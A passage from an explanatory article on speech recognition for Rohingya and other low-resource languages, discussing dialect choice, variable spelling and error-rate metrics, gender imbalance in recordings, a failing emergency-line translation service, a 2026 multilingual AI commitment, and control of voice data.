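A team that works on one language can also replace the vocabulary of an existing model. Rust and colleagues gave mBERT a dedicated vocabulary and retrained only its token layer before the usual fine-tuning for each task. The resulting models beat the original mBERT in 20 of 24 comparisons. Among the fine-tuned versions of Whisper in *BuzzASR*, new vocabularies helped most in Lao and Burmese. Replacing the vocabulary keeps sequences short and avoids training a large model from scratch, but the team still needs enough text in the language to build the vocabulary and train the new layer.

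## Rohingya: what an error rate does not measure

Most of the experiments so far report a score on a test set, which doesn't show whether people can use the system. *How human input can help NLP research meet real-world needs in emergencies* (Kemp, Castillejo and colleagues, LT4CPR 2026) examines that question for Rohingya, which has between 1.8 and 2.8 million speakers. It is a field report by staff of CLEAR Global, the nonprofit that runs Translators without Borders, from a workshop on language technology in crises. More than a million Rohingya refugees live in Bangladesh and depend heavily on humanitarian aid, according to UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Bangladesh* (2026).

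Kemp and colleagues think voice technology could reach people now excluded by language or illiteracy, but they argue that no automated benchmark can show whether it does. A developer also has to find out whether the system handles the right variety of the language, works for women as well as men, writes in a suitable script and produces output good enough for people to communicate.

### Choosing the variety

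Translators without Borders' *Languages in the Rohingya response* (2019) lists six languages involved in the aid effort: Rohingya, Chittagonian, Bangla, Burmese, Rakhine and English. A developer with few Rohingya recordings might reasonably train on Chittagonian, which people speak around the camps and which Wikipedia's *Rohingya language* describes as very much mutually intelligible with Rohingya.

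Aid agencies have also relied on the similarity between Rohingya and Chittagonian when assigning staff. In a survey cited in CLEAR Global's *Knowledge to action* (2023), 72% of respondents said their organisation used Rohingya-speaking volunteers, but 74% said it used Chittagonian-speaking staff for day-to-day communication with refugees. One volunteer warned that many camp residents, especially older people and children, do not fully understand Chittagonian. Translators without Borders' *Bridging community and humanitarian approaches to SRH in Rohingya communities* (2022) found that refugees want staff to discuss reproductive health in Rohingya without mixing in Chittagonian, Bangla or English.

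A recogniser trained and tested on Chittagonian could therefore have a low error rate and still fail many Rohingya speakers, because the test contains none of their speech. Kemp and colleagues treat it as an open question who should decide which variety a system serves.

### Scripts and spellings

Rohingya had no script of its own until Maulana Mohammed Hanif created one in the 1980s, according to Rohingya Khobor's *A language fighting for survival*. Before that, people wrote it in Arabic, Urdu or Burmese script. Wikipedia also lists Latin letters among the scripts in use. CLEAR Global notes that the language still lacks a widely used script, so any output script will suit only some readers.

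Spelling also varies within a single script. Wikipedia gives the language's own name in two Hanifi spellings. The table transliterates them sign by sign, with ´ for a tone mark.

| Spelling | Signs |
|---|---|
| First | r u h ´ a ng g y a |
| Second | r w ´ a y ng g y a |

If the reference transcript has the first spelling and the recogniser outputs the second, the scoring program counts one substitution (w for u), one deletion (h) and one insertion (the first y). The reference has nine characters, so the character error rate (CER) is 3/9, or 33%. The word error rate (WER) for this one word is 100%, even though the recogniser has made no mistake that a reader would object to.

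If half the words in a text have two acceptable spellings, and the transcriber and the recogniser each pick one at random, their spellings will differ for a quarter of all words. The WER is then 25% even if the recogniser identifies every word correctly. The two Ikema annotators in Taguchi and colleagues' experiment disagreed on far more than that.

One remedy is to score the output against every acceptable transcript and keep the best result. If *R* is the set of acceptable transcripts, then

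$$\mathrm{WER} = 100 \times \min_{r \in R} \frac{S_r + D_r + I_r}{N_r}$$

A sentence with five words that each have two spellings has 32 acceptable transcripts, so in practice it is easier to list the alternatives for each word than to list every transcript. Someone still has to decide which spellings to accept. Two of the five research questions in the field report concern this problem: where a spelling standard comes from when none exists, and what counts as a correct transcription when spellings legitimately differ.

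Rohingya refugees consistently prefer spoken information, according to CLEAR Global, so a useful service might take a spoken question and answer it aloud. Spelling in the transcript would then matter less, because nobody would read it. The text would only need to be consistent enough for the next program to process.

### One wrong word

WER counts every word equally, though some matter far more than others. In an invented call to a clinic, given in English for simplicity, the caller says, "My son has had diarrhoea for two days and he cannot drink." The table shows two possible transcripts of these 12 words.

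| Transcript | Word errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| My son has had diarrhoea for two days and he can drink | 1 | 8.3% |
| Me son had diarrhea since 2 day and he cannot drink | 6 | 50% |

Being unable to drink is a danger sign in a child with diarrhoea. A nurse using the first transcript for triage might leave this child waiting. The second transcript is clumsy, but the nurse would still get all the important information from it.

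A weighted error rate can correct the ranking. Let *e*ᵢ be 1 if the transcript gets word *i* wrong and 0 otherwise, and let *w*ᵢ be the importance of the word:

$$E = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If "cannot" has a weight of 10 and each of the other 11 words has a weight of 1, the first transcript scores 10/21, or 48%, and the second 6/21, or 29%. But the 10 is arbitrary, and in another message the crucial word might be a place or a dose. Kemp and colleagues ask who should decide which errors matter most, and think the speakers need to be involved.

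Even an accurate recogniser will make some dangerous mistakes. If each message has four crucial words, and each word has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 19% of messages will have an error in at least one of them.

A high error rate can also be acceptable if the task doesn't require recognising every word. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Humanitarian Applications in Somali* (Menon, Biswas and colleagues, 2018) describes a recogniser built from 1.57 hours of transcribed speech, with a WER of 53.75%. It was part of a United Nations effort to spot keywords in speech to support relief programmes. If a broadcast mentions "cholera" five times and the system has a 53.75% chance of missing each mention, it has a better than 95% chance of catching at least one. This rough calculation ignores false alarms, but it shows why a recogniser that would be useless for taking a patient's history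 could help someone monitor the radio.

### Correct words, wrong meaning

A perfect transcript can still mislead whoever acts on it. A Rohingya patient with diarrhoea may say *gaa-lamani biaram*, which literally means "my body is falling apart", according to Michigan Public's *Finding The Right Words To Help Rohingya Refugees* (2018). If a system transcribed the phrase correctly and translated it word for word, its word error rate would be zero, but the nurse would still have to guess what was wrong with the patient.

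An aid worker quoted in The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, said that Rohingya women often use *gosol*, the word for a shower, to mean menstruation, and that an interpreter may not understand. In the same article, a Rohingya translator recalled that "gender-based violence" was first translated as "violent women".

A message can fail even when its words are clear, and measures of transcription or translation accuracy would not detect that failure. Aid workers used to tell refugees to put a water purification tablet in their water, wait 30 minutes and drink. In Devex's *700 words and expressions to help aid workers communicate with Rohingya refugees*, a programme director explained that some people avoided the tablets because the instruction to add an unknown substance led to rumours. Staff then learned to compare the tablets with a purification method the refugees had used in Myanmar.

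### Women's voices

A test set can also underrepresent some speakers. Suppose men provide 80% of the test recordings and have an error rate of 10%, while women provide 20% and have an error rate of 40%. The average is 16%, which matches neither group's rate. Such an imbalance in recordings is plausible for many languages. The New Testament readings that Meta used for MMS, for example, often have a single male speaker.

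Recording more Rohingya women takes deliberate effort. CLEAR Global reports that men prefer loudspeaker announcements and community meetings, while door-to-door visits are critical for reaching women. A project that recruits speakers at meetings or through a phone app could easily miss women who rarely leave home. Their absence would affect the vocabulary in the recordings as well as the voices, because training data mostly from men may contain few examples of how women talk about their own health.

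Separate error rates for women and men would show a difference in accuracy, but they would not cover women who have no phone or who won't discuss a private matter with a machine.

### Who is shut out

When Rohingya refugees arrived in large numbers in 2017, aid agencies collected complaints almost entirely through hotlines and suggestion boxes. CLEAR Global found these ineffective because many refugees had no phone or could not read, and the hotlines lacked operators who spoke Rohingya. Most refugees surveyed at the time struggled to communicate with aid workers through any channel. Agencies later added face-to-face conversations with Rohingya-speaking volunteers, which helped more women give their views.

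This exclusion is well documented, but speech recognition did not cause it, and a good recogniser would not fully solve it. A recogniser could replace some of the missing operators, but many refugees would still lack phones, and many consider complaining culturally unacceptable.

Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a US city of 900,000 people whose emergency line had added machine translation in 55 languages to its text-message service. In September 2025, two staff members of a local refugee organisation tested the service in their native languages, Arabic and Nepali, using phrases from real text messages. Both had trouble getting through.

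For Arabic, the system was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. Arabic has plenty of training data, so the system could have scored well on a benchmark in the standard language. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, although most of the area's Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The Nepali tester could not find all the symbols needed on a Devanagari keyboard.

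The people running the service had little chance of noticing such problems. Court and colleagues report that the software provider had given them no evaluation data and that no human translator checked the messages. The person texting can't correct a mistake because they see neither the translation nor which language the software detected.

Anyone who can phone can still get a human interpreter, and about 4,000 of the line's 670,000 calls in 2024 used one. The people most at risk are those who need to text because they are deaf or cannot safely speak. Court and colleagues document that the service failed two realistic tests after it launched. They fear that a mistranslation could lead to deaths, but they do not record any injury.

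Kemp and colleagues cite press reports that reliance on translation software has jeopardised asylum applications. In health care, harm from misrecognised Rohingya speech is still a prediction, though a reasonable one given how often human interpreters have misunderstood patients. Kemp and colleagues expect the growth of AI to worsen the exclusion of people who speak languages like Rohingya unless developers make more use of what the communities know.

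### The September 2026 commitment

On September 21, 2026, 60 signatories announced a plan to extend AI to far more languages. Within five years, they want an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in today's models to be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice". The signatories listed in the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, UNICEF, the World Bank and Masakhane, an African research network. Neither Meta nor CLEAR Global is on the list.

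The commitment, set out in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, covers four areas of work: shared data under open licences, benchmarks to track progress, working tools that any developer can use, and safeguards for privacy, consent and control of data. The signatories also promise to report on their progress.

They say that AI needs to work well enough for speakers "to accomplish what matters to them". That is a better standard than an error rate, but the commitment does not explain how to test it. It also specifies no languages, minimum accuracy or amount of funding. The coalition plans to work out its structure and governance over the following year.

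Even the starting point is uncertain without a definition of who counts as able to use AI. CLEAR Global's *Collecting voice data for low-resource languages* estimates that around four billion people lack access to voice technology, so the two figures evidently count different things.

A target measured in people also favours large languages, as do the speaker-weighted averages of Blasi and colleagues. Even at the highest estimate, Rohingya speakers are less than 0.1% of the 3.4 billion, so the coalition could reach more than 99.9% of its target without serving any of them. To prevent this, it could also report how many languages meet a minimum standard, based on tests in which women and men who speak each language try to complete real tasks.

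### Who controls the recordings

The commitment is to both open data and data sovereignty, which can conflict. Open data lets a small team build a recogniser without permission or a large budget, and it lets outsiders check a developer's results. Zolkepli's comparison of 28 recognisers depended on public recordings. For Rohingya, freococo has released 357.55 hours of Voice of America broadcasts as public domain in *rohingya_asr_audio*. New recordings can help more than new methods, as Meta's commissioned speech did for Omnilingual ASR, and if they are kept private, others have to pay to collect them again.

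One argument for community control of recordings is that a voice can identify the speaker, which matters especially to refugees who have fled violence. Speakers also can't easily withdraw consent after others have copied the files. Someone who agrees to record sentences for a health hotline may not want a company to use them for advertising or a government for surveillance, but a fully open licence generally doesn't let the speaker choose. CLEAR Global's *Language technology for humanitarian action* (2024) recommends involving communities in deciding which applications their data will support, and identifying where they don't want language technology at all.

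Some projects share data openly but restrict its use. Common Voice (2026) offers a small collection of spontaneous speech in Rakhine, another language of Myanmar. The licence waives copyright, but Common Voice forbids users to identify the speakers or share the files elsewhere. Such rules are hard to enforce once people have downloaded the recordings.

It would make sense to restrict some recordings more than others. Radio presenters chose to speak in public, so releasing their broadcasts poses less risk than releasing a refugee's account of an illness. A community organisation could keep the more personal recordings, run other people's models on them, and publish only the scores. Outside researchers could then compare systems on realistic speech but could not train on it without the organisation's agreement.
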